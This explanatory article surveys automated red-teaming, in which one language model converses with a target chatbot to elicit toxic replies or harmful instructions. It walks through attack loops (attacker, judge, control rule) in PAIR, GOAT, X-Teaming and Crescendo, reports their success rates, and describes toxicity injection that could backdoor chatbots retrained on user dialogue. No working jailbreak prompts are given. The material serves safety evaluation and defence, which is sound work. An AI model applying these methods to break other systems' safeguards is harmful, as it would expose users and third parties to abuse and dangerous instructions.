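# Language models as automated attackers of other chatbots

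## What is an automated attacker that talks to a chatbot?

An automated attacker is a large language model instructed to pose as an ordinary user, hold a conversation with another chatbot and steer it towards output that the chatbot's developers tried to prevent, such as hate speech or directions for a crime. A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue a piece of writing, and a chatbot is such a program set up to answer messages. Two of them can therefore talk to each other, and the target handles the attacker's messages as it would a person's. A person writes the attacker's instructions and starts the exchange, but the two programs write all the messages.

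The usual set-up has an *attacker model* that writes the user's side of the conversation, a *target chatbot* that answers, and a *judge* (a small classifier or another large language model) that scores the answers for toxicity or harm. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists the same three parts in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems and notes that the technique refines attempts without human intervention.

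The idea goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company DeepMind. In it, Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), wrote questions for a chatbot built on the same model. The attacker produces an input x, the target returns an output y, and a classifier r(x, y) predicts whether y is harmful. In the simplest version, half a million generated questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, or 3.7%. Only 2.3% of the questions were offensive, so the target mostly failed on questions that looked innocent.

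Automated attackers can now hold whole conversations with their targets. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) used four large reasoning models as attackers. These are language models trained to work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. The attacker received instructions only at the start of each conversation, including one of 70 harmful goals, and then exchanged ten rounds of messages with one of nine target chatbots. Testing every combination of attacker, goal and target took 25,200 attacker messages. The targets had a one-line instruction to be helpful and saw the entire conversation, but they saw only the attacker's version of the goal, not the researchers' wording.

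Although no person writes the messages, an automated attacker still takes human work before the conversation begins. Hagendorff and colleagues tuned the attacker's instructions through extensive pretesting, and when they cut the instructions down to a brief order, the attacker did not appear able to succeed. Once written, one set of instructions serves for thousands of exchanges.

### Why the conversation is open to attack

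A chatbot forms each reply from text that stands in front of it. Software puts together the *system prompt* (the operator's standing instructions, which the user normally does not see) and the conversation so far, and the model continues that text one token, or word fragment, at a time. Each token depends on everything before it, including the part of the reply already written. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing attacks that run over several messages, write the step as

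r_t = M(q_t | H_{t−1})

where M is the target chatbot, q_t the attacker's message at turn t, r_t the reply, and H_{t−1} the record of all earlier messages and replies. The new pair (q_t, r_t) then joins the record, and the next reply depends on that longer record.

Target chatbots differ in how much of the conversation they have as context. The small chatbots in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues, 2023) used only the last three turns, whereas the targets in the study by Hagendorff and colleagues had all ten rounds.

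The formula shows how the attacker can influence the target. The attacker writes every q, and the target writes each r in response. Each reply then becomes part of the input for the next. After a few exchanges, nearly all of the target's input, apart from the system prompt, is either the attacker's text or a reply to it.

In an early study, Perez and colleagues generated 4,000 dialogues with each of several methods, up to eight messages a side. Under every adversarial method, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on. A reply was also more likely to be offensive when more of the replies before it were. They concluded that a chatbot should end a dialogue that turns offensive as early as possible. The second finding is a correlation, though. In a dialogue with five offensive replies in a row, the attacker has also found something that works, and the figures do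 not separate that from any influence of the chatbot's own earlier replies.

One way developers defend chatbots against attack is safety training, in which they further train a model that can already converse to favour harmless replies and refusals. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model for answers that people prefer. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, had people attack models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. The models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger. The other types, including a model that was only prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, showed no such trend.

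The other obstacle is the filter, a separate classifier that looks for forbidden content. An operator can run one over the training data before the chatbot learns from it, or over each reply before the user receives it. Either kind has trouble with an objective that no single message contains. Zhang and colleagues argue that many safety mechanisms work best when harmful intent is explicit and sits in one message, and are less suited to intent that develops over a long exchange of messages that may each look benign. This is a reason to judge the conversation as a whole. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does so with a separate moderator model, trained to find malicious intent spread across a dialogue and alert the target chatbot.

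### Who receives the bad output

These conversations can do two kinds of damage. One is *elicitation*, in which the attacker gets the target to produce forbidden output within the attacker's own conversation. The target's parameters don't change, so the next user gets the same chatbot. Elicitation is usually called a *jailbreak* when safety training should have prevented the output.

In *toxicity injection*, the attacker feeds toxic dialogue into the data the operator later uses to retrain the chatbot. The retrained chatbot then gives toxic replies to other users who have done nothing unusual. The attack works only if the operator uses dialog-based learning, which means periodically retraining a deployed chatbot on its recent conversations with users.

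Weeks and colleagues distinguish attacks by whom they harm. They complain that earlier studies measured how readily a chatbot turns toxic under adversarial queries but left unclear how such queries could harm anyone other than the attacker. The complaint seems right for a private chat but is weaker for a chatbot in an open forum, where several people share one thread and all of them see an elicited insult even though the model has not changed. Microsoft's Tay, which posted racist messages on Twitter in 2016, is hard to classify. Perez and colleagues describe users provoking it into offensive tweets, while Weeks and colleagues count it as injection.

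### Toxic content and harmful instructions

Studies also differ in what they count as bad output. *Toxic content* means insults, threats, hate speech, harassment and similar language that harms the person who reads it. *Harmful instructions* are practical help with a dangerous or illegal act, and any injury falls on somebody outside the conversation.

If an attacker model elicits an insult in a private chat, only a program reads it, so nobody is hurt unless someone publishes the transcript. Toxic content matters most where it reaches other users, which is why it fits naturally with injection. Harmful instructions, however, are dangerous as soon as the chatbot produces them, even if the attacker is a program, because a person can later read the log and act on it.

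Older work measures toxic content. *Why So Toxic?* (Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues, 2022) scored chatbots' replies with Perspective API, a Google service that rates text from 0 to 1, and counted 0.5 or more as toxic. Weeks and colleagues trained their own classifier. So did Perez and colleagues, who found that Perspective, which did not consider the dialogue history, was inaccurate for their purpose. Most recent work measures harmful instructions instead. Hagendorff and colleagues use 70 goals in seven fields, from cybercrime to poison, and Zhang and colleagues use 159 harmful behaviours from a standard collection called HarmBench. A high success rate at getting harmful instructions is therefore poor evidence of how easily the same chatbot would turn abusive. A judge made for one kind of harm also can't simply be used for another, since, as Perez and colleagues point out, a hate speech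 classifier will not detect misinformation.

Every success rate depends on a judge, and the judge's errors affect how to interpret the results. Weeks and colleagues deliberately tuned their classifier to favor precision over recall, so 95.8% of the replies it marked as toxic were toxic, but it found only 65.9% of all toxic replies. Their toxicity rates are therefore more likely too low than too high.

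Hagendorff and colleagues had three language models rate each reply from 0 to 5, with the top score reserved for guidance detailed enough for a layperson to follow. On 100 replies that the researchers also scored themselves, the average human and average machine scores agreed closely (0.925 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Agreement between the judges on the exact score was only moderate, with a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.516, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers could not check whether all the elicited instructions were correct, so a top score means only that a reply looked usable. When Zhang and colleagues had different judges score the same attack outputs, measured success changed substantially because the judges set the boundary between partial progress and success in different places. Published success rates are therefore hardly comparable when they come from different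 judges.

### What the attacker can see and do

A *threat model* is a description of what an attacker can access. The usual threat model for these attacks gives the attacker little access. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the attacker can send text and read the replies, but cannot see the chatbot's parameters, the probabilities behind each word, the model's internal states, any safety classifiers or the system prompt. Security researchers call this a black-box attack, and anyone with an account on a commercial chatbot has this level of access.

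Attackers rely on conversation when they have no better access to the model. NIST lists attackers who control the model itself, for example because its developer has published the parameters. They can remove its refusals by further training, so they don't need to persuade it through conversation.

An attacker with black-box access does not always need to send the target many messages. Si and colleagues trained their attacker on their own machines, using replies they had collected from two public chatbots, and then sent its questions to three others. Perez and colleagues also warn that inputs that work against one model often work against another. An operator who watches only for heavy traffic from one account could miss an attacker that was trained elsewhere.

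For toxicity injection, the threat model also includes a chatbot that learns from its conversations with users. Weeks and colleagues assume an attacker who controls one or more user accounts, each run by an automated agent without supervision. The attacker has no say in how the operator trains the chatbot and writes only one side of some conversations, since ordinary users also talk to it. In classical data poisoning, where an attacker plants corrupt examples in a training set, the attacker has full control over the data. Here the attacker controls only part of the data, by chatting. NIST treats control of training data and the ability to send queries as separate capabilities, but when a chatbot learns from its users, the ability to send queries also gives an attacker some control over the training data.

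### What an attacker might want

The best-documented motives for attacking language models are mild. *Summon a demon and bind it* (2025), an interview study of people who attack these models, found that curiosity and fun drove them, along with some concern about the harms of deploying such systems. The study defines the activity as non-malicious and manual, so its findings may not apply to people who run automated attackers, who did not take part and may have quite different motives.

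The other motives are largely suppositions:

- **Obtaining forbidden content.** NIST calls this "misuse enablement" and gives it a category of its own. It is the obvious reason to elicit harmful instructions, and most of the recent experiments presuppose it. A category in a taxonomy is still not a record of who has done it.
- **Harming a group of users.** Weeks and colleagues describe how an attacker could plant a *backdoor*, a learned association that makes a chatbot abusive only when a chosen word or phrase appears, and so aim the abuse at people who voice certain political beliefs. Bimal Viswanath, one of the researchers, told Virginia Tech's news service that such an attack "could be driven by ideology" or serve to manipulate certain populations. He was speaking of what could happen.
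- **Embarrassing the operator.** Here the effect is on record and the intention much less so. Microsoft withdrew Tay, and Si and colleagues note that the South Korean chatbot Luda was suspended in 2021 over hateful speech. Neither withdrawal proves that anyone set out to bring it about.
- **Disabling a service.** NIST lists disruption of other users' access among attackers' goals. An attacker might not need a technical failure for that, if enough toxic output makes the operator switch the chatbot off.

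### Attack and red teaming

Developers run the same programs against their own chatbots to find weaknesses as an adversary would. They call this *red teaming*, a term that *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces to US military simulations of the 1960s, in which planners tried to anticipate Soviet threats. NVIDIA, the chip maker, describes red teaming of language models as common industry practice and dates its beginning to 2023, but Perez and colleagues and Ganguli and colleagues had both published on it in 2022.

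A red team differs from an attacker in purpose and permission, not technique. NIST lists "automated model-based red teaming" as an attack technique, alongside methods for jailbreaking by hand. Si and colleagues offer their program as a tool for auditing online platforms but concede that others could misuse it to harm users. Zhang and colleagues built their framework to compare existing attacks, and they combined the best parts of two of them into a new attack that beat both on 19 of 21 targets. They released their code, while Hagendorff and colleagues share their attacker's instructions only on request, for research and safety evaluation.

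Perez and colleagues describe how a red team's position differs from an outside attacker's. An outside attacker needs only one success, while a red team has to guard against every possible attack, including kinds of harm it never thought to test for. But the red team can send as many messages as its computing budget allows, whereas commercial services often limit outsiders. It can also inspect the model's parameters and training data. Keeping those details secret gives some protection too, though less than it seems to, because an attacker can practise on a similar model. Perez and colleagues rate time as the red team's greatest advantage, because it can find and repair a failure before the chatbot has any users.

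## How does one language model steer a conversation with another?

The attacker model, the target chatbot and the judge work in a loop, and after each score a control rule picks the next step. In plain notation, one turn looks like this:

q = A(g, H)

r = M(H, q)

s = J(g, H, r)

As before, M is the target, q the attacker's message, r the reply and H the record of the conversation. The new symbols are g for the goal, A for the attacker model, J for the judge and s for the judge's score. The control rule determines from s whether the attack continues, changes approach or stops.

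The first line describes the steering. Because H contains the target's last reply, the attacker's next message can depend on whether that reply was a refusal, a partial answer or a change of subject. Questions prepared in advance can't adapt this way. The target's formula doesn't include g, so the target can infer the conversation's purpose only from the messages.

### What each part does and how it fails

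The goal decides what counts as success, and some goals are much easier than others. In *X-Teaming*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran a multi-turn attacker on the HarmBench goals and achieved every cybercrime goal on all but one of the target chatbots. On Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same attacker achieved only 48.1% of the misinformation goals. A study's overall success rate therefore depends on its mix of goals. If a goal is vague, the attacker and the judge may interpret it differently, and the attacker then collects replies that the judge doesn't count.

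The attacker and the target can have different versions of the record H. The attacker's copy often includes scores and its own notes, while the target's holds at most the messages and replies. Long records can hurt the attacker. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, found that success dropped in runs of more than 50 steps because the attacker got stuck repeating itself. In the X-Teaming experiments, the average successful attack fit within the target's context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). These averages ranged from 1,647 to 5,330 tokens, depending on the target, and the smallest window held about 8,000.

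The attacker model has to write messages that fit the conversation and still move it towards the goal, and its own safety training can interfere with this. Chao and colleagues tried three attackers against the same target and succeeded on 88% of goals with Mixtral, 78% with Vicuna and 69% with GPT-3.5, which was the largest of the three by their count. They suspect that GPT-3.5 did worst partly because it had safety training that the two open models lacked, and partly because it followed the required output format less reliably. *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, a 2024 Meta paper by Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues, describes an attacker that avoids the safety-training problem because Meta had trained it to be helpful whether or not the request was safe.

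The target's replies, including refusals, are added to the conversation history H, so the attacker can respond to a refusal and keep going. Chatbots usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same approach may fail once and work the next time. This makes the attack hard to measure, because one failed conversation is weak evidence that a target is safe.

Judges can flag harmless replies or miss real jailbreaks, and reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority verdict of three expert annotators on 100 prompts and replies. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often (88%), but it wrongly flagged 16% of the harmless cases. Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, wrongly flagged only 7% but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. The researchers chose Llama Guard anyway because they preferred to undercount jailbreaks. When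 a judge runs inside an attack loop, a false alarm also ends the attack before it has succeeded, and a miss makes the attacker abandon or keep revising a prompt that had already worked.

The control rule determines what the attacker does after each reply. Zhang and colleagues list four options: advance to the next turn, retry the current one, restart from an earlier point, or end the attack. Because the number of messages is limited, the rule can waste them by continuing a conversation that is making no progress or by abandoning one that needed another turn.

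### Four turns with a shop's chatbot

Suppose a shop runs a chatbot that must never insult a customer, and a tester wants to know whether it ever will. The goal g is a reply that insults the customer. The judge scores each reply from 1 (courteous) to 5 (a plain insult). The control rule goes on while the score holds or rises, changes course when it falls, and stops at 5 or after seven turns. An invented run might go as follows:

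| Turn | The chatbot's reply | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explains the returns policy politely | 1 | Go on |
| 2 | Answers the question, with a sarcastic aside about the customer's indecision | 3 | Go on |
| 3 | Apologises for its tone and offers help | 1 | Change course |
| 4 | Calls the customer an idiot | 5 | Stop |

The attacker got nothing usable on turn 1, so this chatbot would have passed a single-message test. By turn 4, the record H contained the chatbot's own sarcastic aside, and the chatbot generated its reply as a continuation of that record. It is hard to tell from one run whether the aside made the insult more likely. To find out, the tester would have to repeat the conversation without turn 2.

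The result also depends on the settings. With a limit of three turns, the attack would have failed. A harsher judge might have scored the sarcasm as a 5 and ended the attack on turn 2. The report would then list an "insult" that many shopkeepers wouldn't mind. In either case, the attack elicits behavior from the chatbot without changing the chatbot for the next customer.

### The first attackers had only part of the loop

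In the basic experiment by Perez and colleagues, which used half a million generated questions, neither the attacker nor the target had any conversation history, so the target's replies could not affect the next question. The formulas reduce to q = A(g) and r = M(q), and the classifier scored the replies afterwards.

Perez and colleagues then used the results to train the attacker further, rather than feeding them back in conversation. In one version they trained it on questions that had drawn offensive replies, and in another they used reinforcement learning to reward it for each success. The share of questions that drew an offensive reply rose from 3.7% to over 40% at one setting, but 78% of the questions at that setting contained the same word. The attacker kept exploiting one weakness, which is enough for somebody who needs a single success but not much use to a developer who wants a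 list of faults. A heavier penalty for straying from the attacker's original way of writing produced questions about as difficult and varied as those of paid human adversaries.

The attacker model's questions also exposed different faults from those found by human-written questions. People wrote openly offensive questions 36% of the time, compared with at most 19% for the attacker model. Perez and colleagues listed the 100 noun phrases most strongly tied to offensive replies from their chatbot, and 37 of them never appeared in the data set of human attacks. The researchers treat human and automated attacks as complementary.

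The same method can find other faults if the judge is changed. When the researchers replaced the offensiveness classifier with a check for 13 consecutive words from the training data, they found 1,709 replies to the half a million questions that leaked training text. They also searched the replies to a new set of 100,000 questions for phone numbers and found 3,206 that contained one. So J need not be a language model if a short program can recognise the fault.

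Perez and colleagues generated whole dialogues between an attacker and a target, as modern attacks do, and both models had the full conversation history. But the classifier scored the dialogues only after they were generated, so no control rule used its scores to steer the conversation.

#### ToxicBuddy

Si and colleagues tested whether a single harmless-looking message could draw a toxic reply from a chatbot. They first sent posts from the forums 4chan and Reddit to two public chatbots, TwitterBot and a small version of BlenderBot, and kept the non-toxic 4chan posts that drew toxic replies. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 on these posts, meaning they trained the existing model further on this small, chosen set of examples. GPT-2 is an early OpenAI language model, and the version they used has 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The fine-tuned model, called ToxicBuddy,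 wrote 3,000 new queries for each test.

The success rate was the share of all queries that were non-toxic but drew a toxic reply. The attacker model's rate on BlenderBot-small was 2.70%, worse than the 5.21% achieved by the original 4chan posts without an attacker model. On TwitterBot it reached 23.47%, nearly nine times the posts' rate.

ToxicBuddy succeeded with 3.27% to 8.27% of its queries on three chatbots that had played no part in the training, and refinements to the method raised the best rate to 10.7%. Queries that people had written to provoke a chatbot succeeded at most 3.5% of the time on the same three. The attack therefore worked on unfamiliar chatbots, although even at the best rate, about nine out of ten queries failed.

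These rates are based on Perspective API's classifications. Si and colleagues compared its labels with their own annotations of 950 sentences and found 92.9% agreement, but most of the sentences were harmless, which makes high agreement fairly easy to reach. A second classifier, made for dialogue, marked only 3.70% of the replies from one target, DialoGPT, as unsafe, compared with the attack's 8.27% rate under Perspective.

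#### Fine-tuning an attacker to hold a conversation

In *Understanding Multi-Turn Toxic Behaviors in Open-Domain Chatbots*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) started with non-toxic queries from ToxicBuddy that had failed to draw toxic replies on their own. They sent chatbots five of these queries in a row, and some of these conversations ended in toxic replies. They then built a multi-turn attacker, ToxicChat, by fine-tuning DialoGPT (a Microsoft chatbot with about 350 million parameters) on 1,000 artificial dialogues assembled from labelled online comments.

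ToxicChat opened each conversation with a sentence from a prepared collection and wrote the rest of its messages itself. Each conversation lasted five turns, and both models received the conversation history. BlenderBot-small gave at least one toxic reply in 67% of conversations, compared with 65% for a large version of DialoGPT and 34% for BlenderBot-large.

The 67% counts every conversation with a toxic reply, including those in which ToxicChat had become abusive first. Only 10% to 12% of conversations with each of the three targets included a toxic reply to a non-toxic message. Each figure comes from about 100 conversations, so chance alone could move the 67% by nine points either way. Si and colleagues' best queries had already succeeded 10.57% of the time on BlenderBot-large with one message each. ToxicChat reached 10% on that chatbot with five messages per conversation, so it is no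 clear advance in drawing toxic replies from non-toxic messages.

A safety test that sends only single sentences can miss toxic replies that come later in a conversation. Chen and colleagues had collected 205 opening sentences that led to toxic replies at some point in a conversation. When they sent each sentence alone, only 37 drew a toxic reply. The other 168, or 82%, would have passed the single-sentence tests that earlier studies used. This is the basis for the paper's claim that existing tools rate 82% of such sentences as safe.

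Fine-tuning alone did little. An early attacker model trained on randomly assembled dialogues got toxic replies in 7% of conversations with the medium-sized DialoGPT, compared with 4% for stock sentences sent without an attacker model. Better training dialogues and opening sentences raised the rate to 42%. Most of the attack's success therefore came from material people had prepared before the conversation began.

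### Attackers that revise their messages

These attackers needed training because small models such as GPT-2 could not follow elaborate instructions. Larger models could, and after 2022 attackers were increasingly general-purpose models given the goal and the method in their instructions. The attacker could now receive the score as feedback during the attack.

The system by Chao and colleagues, PAIR, works this way. The attacker proposes a message, the target answers, and the judge decides whether the reply is a jailbreak. If it isn't, the attacker gets the message, the reply and the verdict back and writes a new version. But the target answers every version afresh, with no memory of the earlier ones:

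q = A(g, H), r = M(q)

PAIR's attacker model learns from its failed attempts, but the target receives each attempt as the first message of a new conversation. A successful attack is therefore a single message that works on its own, which an attacker could reuse on other chatbots. However, PAIR can't use the target's earlier replies to influence its later ones, because each new conversation leaves them out.

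With Mixtral as the attacker and the 100 harmful goals of a standard collection, JailbreakBench, PAIR produced these shares of goals achieved:

| Target | Goals achieved | Messages per success |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88% | 10.0 |
| Gemini-Pro | 73% | 23.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 |
| Llama-2 | 4% | 56.0 |
| Claude-1 | 3% | 13.7 |
| Claude-2 | 0% | none |

Results vary far more between targets than between attackers, which differ by 19 points. Chao and colleagues attribute the variation between targets to the extensive safety training of Llama-2 and the Claude models.

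Despite its name, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) seems to have benefited more from making many fresh starts than from refining any one of them. It ran 30 separate streams for each goal, with at most three messages in each, and most successes came on the first or second message of a stream. When the researchers removed the attacker's instruction to assess its own progress, the success rate on Vicuna fell from 93% to 87%. But the full system had scored 88% on the same target in the main experiment, so a six-point drop is about what one might see between two runs of the same system.

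#### GOAT and X-Teaming

GOAT, the attacker by Pavlova and colleagues, again gives the target the conversation history with each new message, so that r = M(H, q). Its instructions describe seven known jailbreak techniques, which the attacker can choose from and combine as the conversation develops. Before each message, it writes an observation about the last reply, a thought about progress towards the goal and a strategy for the next step. The target sees the message but not this reasoning. GOAT has no judge during the conversation, so the reasoning serves as the control rule. A judge reads the replies afterwards, and the conversation counts as a success if any reply was unsafe.

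Pavlova and colleagues ran ten conversations of up to five turns each for every one of the 100 JailbreakBench goals. At least one of the ten succeeded for 97% of goals against the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and for 88% against GPT-4-Turbo. The success rate for a single conversation could be much lower. If all goals were equally hard and the tries independent, a rate of about 19% per conversation would be enough to reach 88% over ten.

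GOAT's 88% can't be compared directly with PAIR's 48% on GPT-4, because different judges scored the two attacks and PAIR's judge missed nearly half of real jailbreaks. The comparison would otherwise favor GOAT, which pursued the same goals with at most 50 messages each, while PAIR could use 90. The comparison with Crescendo, an earlier multi-turn attack, is better evidence for GOAT. Pavlova and colleagues rebuilt Crescendo with the same attacker model, and GOAT did better within the same five turns.

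X-Teaming divides the attacker's job among several components. A planner (GPT-4o, from OpenAI) drafts a variety of plans for each goal. An attacker model (Qwen-2.5-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba) writes the messages. A verifier, again GPT-4o, scores every reply from 1 to 5, and the score drives the control rule:

- If the score holds or rises, the attacker moves on to the next phase of the plan.
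- If it falls, an optimiser rewrites the message, up to four times, in search of a higher score.
- If the plan runs out before a 5, the planner extends it in the light of the conversation so far.
- A score of 5 ends the attack as a success, and seven turns without one end the conversation.

Large reasoning models, such as the attackers in the study by Hagendorff and colleagues, need no separate planner, since they plan the attack themselves.

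Rahman and colleagues report that their attack succeeded on 98.1% of HarmBench goals against DeepSeek V3, 94.3% against GPT-4o and 87.4% against Gemini 2.0 Flash. It succeeded on 96.2% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only when allowed more plans and turns (50 and ten, respectively). With the same limits, it was less successful against the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, failing on about a third of goals. Successful conversations took about four turns.

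These figures are probably inflated, because the optimiser rewrites messages until GPT-4o's score goes up, and a 5 from GPT-4o also counts as success. If GPT-4o scores some kinds of response too generously, the optimiser will favour messages that produce them, and the results will count them as successes. Rahman and colleagues did compare GPT-4o's verdicts with those of two other judges. GPT-4o agreed with HarmBench's own classifier in 84.5% of cases and with Llama Guard in 69.1%.

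### Which parts account for success

Each of these systems set its own budget and chose its own judge, so their figures can't show which design is best. For MT-JailBench, Zhang and colleagues took five multi-turn attacks, including Crescendo and X-Teaming, and first ran each with generous settings from its original paper. They then allowed every attack the same ten messages to the target, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts, and counted a success only if three different judges agreed. The table gives the share of goals achieved:

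| Attack | GPT-4o, own settings and judge | GPT-4o, equal conditions | GPT-5, own settings and judge | GPT-5, equal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 67.3% | 24.1% | 18.3% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 59.8% | 56.6% | 25.2% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 44.7% | 81.1% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 19.5% | 35.2% | 10.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 7.6% |

The ranking on GPT-4o changes almost completely when the attacks are compared under equal rules instead of their own. Chain of Attack drops from first place to third, and Crescendo rises from fourth to first. The reasons differ by attack. ActorBreaker's success rate fell by more than half when the budget shrank, before any change of judge. Foot-in-the-Door's rate fell only from 86.8% to 79.3% with the smaller budget, but it dropped to 17.6% once two other judges had to agree with its own, which shows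 that its high score had come mostly from a lenient judge.

X-Teaming's results against GPT-4o show the combined effect of the test conditions. Rahman and colleagues reported a success rate of 94.3%. Zhang and colleagues got 87.9% with generous settings, 71.7% with the limited budget, and 59.8% when all three judges had to agree. The lowest figure is more than a third below the published rate, although the target was the same. It isn't necessarily the true rate, because requiring unanimity lets the strictest judge overrule the others and probably excludes some real successes.

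Zhang and colleagues tested which component matters most by replacing parts of Crescendo, one at a time, with parts from the other attacks. The part that writes the messages made the largest difference. Crescendo's was the best of the five, and replacing it with any other lowered success substantially. Changing the refinement step, which repairs a message after a bad reply, and the control rule brought more moderate gains.

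Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest of the five attacks under equal conditions, are also the only two that write each message after seeing the previous reply, using A(g, H) throughout in the notation above. The other three begin with A(g), drafting the sequence in advance and repairing it when something goes wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest that adapting to each reply may explain why the first two are stronger. That seems plausible, but the comparison covers only five attacks, and these two may be better written in other respects.

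A large stock of plans mattered less than X-Teaming's design implies. Zhang and colleagues compared X-Teaming's message writer, which used a new plan for every run, with Crescendo's, which followed one fixed strategy and relied on randomness to vary the runs. Crescendo reached a high success rate within the first few runs, while X-Teaming climbed more slowly to about the same level. Rahman and colleagues had found that going from 10 plans to 40 raised success from 70.7% to 97.6% on one target, which they attributed to the diversity of the plans. Some of that gain may come from having four times as many tries, as with PAIR's 30 streams.

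The swapping experiment changed the parts in a fixed order and carried the best version forward, so it tested refinement and control mainly with Crescendo's message writer and shows less about how they work with others. They could help that writer a lot. The new attack that Zhang and colleagues assembled combined it with X-Teaming's refinement and control rule, and on several targets it beat plain Crescendo by more than 20 percentage points. However, only one judge scored this comparison, using the kind of five-point scale that X-Teaming's refinement step tries to push upwards, so part of the margin may again come from optimizing for the judge's score.

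## How often do automated attackers succeed against modern chatbots?

In the main experiment by Hagendorff and colleagues, automated attackers achieved 97.14% of their harmful goals against at least one of nine chatbots. Against Claude 4 Sonnet, the most resistant of the nine, they achieved 2.86%. Neither figure is the chance that a given conversation succeeds, and the published totals allow only a rough estimate of it.

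The four attackers were the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 3 Mini and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. Each attacker pursued each of the 70 goals once against each target, for a total of 2,520 ten-turn conversations. The researchers generated the goals with Grok 3 and checked them by hand. They avoided the standard collections because they found many items redundant, nonsensical or otherwise unsuitable.

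GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 scored every reply on the scale from 0 to 5. Their scores were strongly correlated (the mean intraclass correlation was 0.883, where 1 is perfect). But Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 were also targets, so each graded some of its own replies. The researchers scored only 100 of the 25,200 replies themselves, which is a weak check for self-grading bias.

### What the 97.14% figure counts

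An attack success rate is usually a share of goals, not of replies or conversations. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write out the common definition, in which a goal counts as achieved if the judge accepts at least one of up to K replies:

success rate = (goals with at least one accepted reply among K) / (all goals)

In the experiment by Hagendorff and colleagues, each of four attackers pursued every goal against each of nine targets for ten turns, which produced 360 replies per goal. A goal counted as a success if at least one of those replies received the top score. That happened for 68 of the 70 goals (97.14%).

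The chance of success in a single conversation must be much lower. Across all nine targets, the four attackers achieved 63, 61, 50 and 9 goals. No attacker can have achieved more goals than that against a single target, so at most 183 of each target's 280 conversations (65%) contained a top-scoring reply. For GPT-4o, against which the attackers achieved 43 different goals between them, the share was between 15%, if only one attacker achieved each goal, and 49%, if every attacker achieved as many of the 43 as its own total allows.

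Individual replies received the top score even less often. The share was highest for cybercrime goals, at 7.89% of replies, and lowest for drug-related goals, at 2.31%. These figures understate the danger of a whole conversation, because the opening turns are harmless by design and some attackers stopped after succeeding.

*Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, repeats the headline figure of 97.14% in a later update as an "overall success rate" without explaining what it counts. A reader could easily misread it as meaning that 97 of every 100 attacks work.

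The choice of judge can distort a success rate just as badly. Nguyen and colleagues ran PAIR, the attacker that refines a single message, against three small open models. When the judge only checked that a reply contained no stock refusal phrase, PAIR achieved 88% of goals on Llama 2, 96% on Vicuna and 90% on Qwen3-8B. When a language model judged whether the reply was specific and convincing, the rates were 8%, 34% and 20%. Hagendorff and colleagues counted only top scores, a demanding standard, so their high headline rate reflects the many chances at each goal rather than lenient judging.

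### Results by attacker

The four attackers differed widely in how often they succeeded. In the table, an attacker succeeds at a goal if at least one of the nine targets gave a top-scoring reply. Each attacker received 6,300 replies in all.

| Attacker | Goals achieved (of 70) | Share | Average harm score | Refusals by targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 90% | 1.85 | 1,236 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 61 | 87.14% | 2.19 | 1,014 |
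| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 71.43% | 1.70 | 801 |
| Qwen3 235B | 9 | 12.86% | 0.55 | 2,003 |

In an August 2025 preprint, Hagendorff and colleagues gave 95% confidence intervals for these shares. The intervals for DeepSeek-R1 (80.8% to 95.1%) and Grok 3 Mini (77.3% to 93.1%) overlap, so the order of the two may be due to chance. Qwen3 235B, at 6.9% to 22.7%, is clearly worse than the rest.

DeepSeek-R1 achieved the most goals, but Grok 3 Mini had the higher average harm score because it kept asking for detail and practical applications after it succeeded. The harm scores in its conversations therefore stayed high or kept rising. DeepSeek-R1 usually stopped after a success. Sometimes it refused to continue, citing ethical or safety limits, and sometimes it only summarised what the target had written. Gemini 2.5 Flash typically got one top-scoring reply, often thanked the target and asked nothing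 more. Grok 3 Mini's persistence could matter more than DeepSeek-R1's two extra goals to someone who wants a usable set of instructions.

Qwen3 235B failed mostly because of its own mistakes, not the targets' defences. It often wrote out its plan in its messages to the target, despite instructions not to, which allowed the target to recognise the attack and refuse. It also confused its role and steered the conversation to safe topics, as a defender would. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Flash met the fewest refusals of the four attackers but achieved 13 fewer goals than DeepSeek-R1, so an attacker can evidently keep a conversation friendly without obtaining anything harmful.

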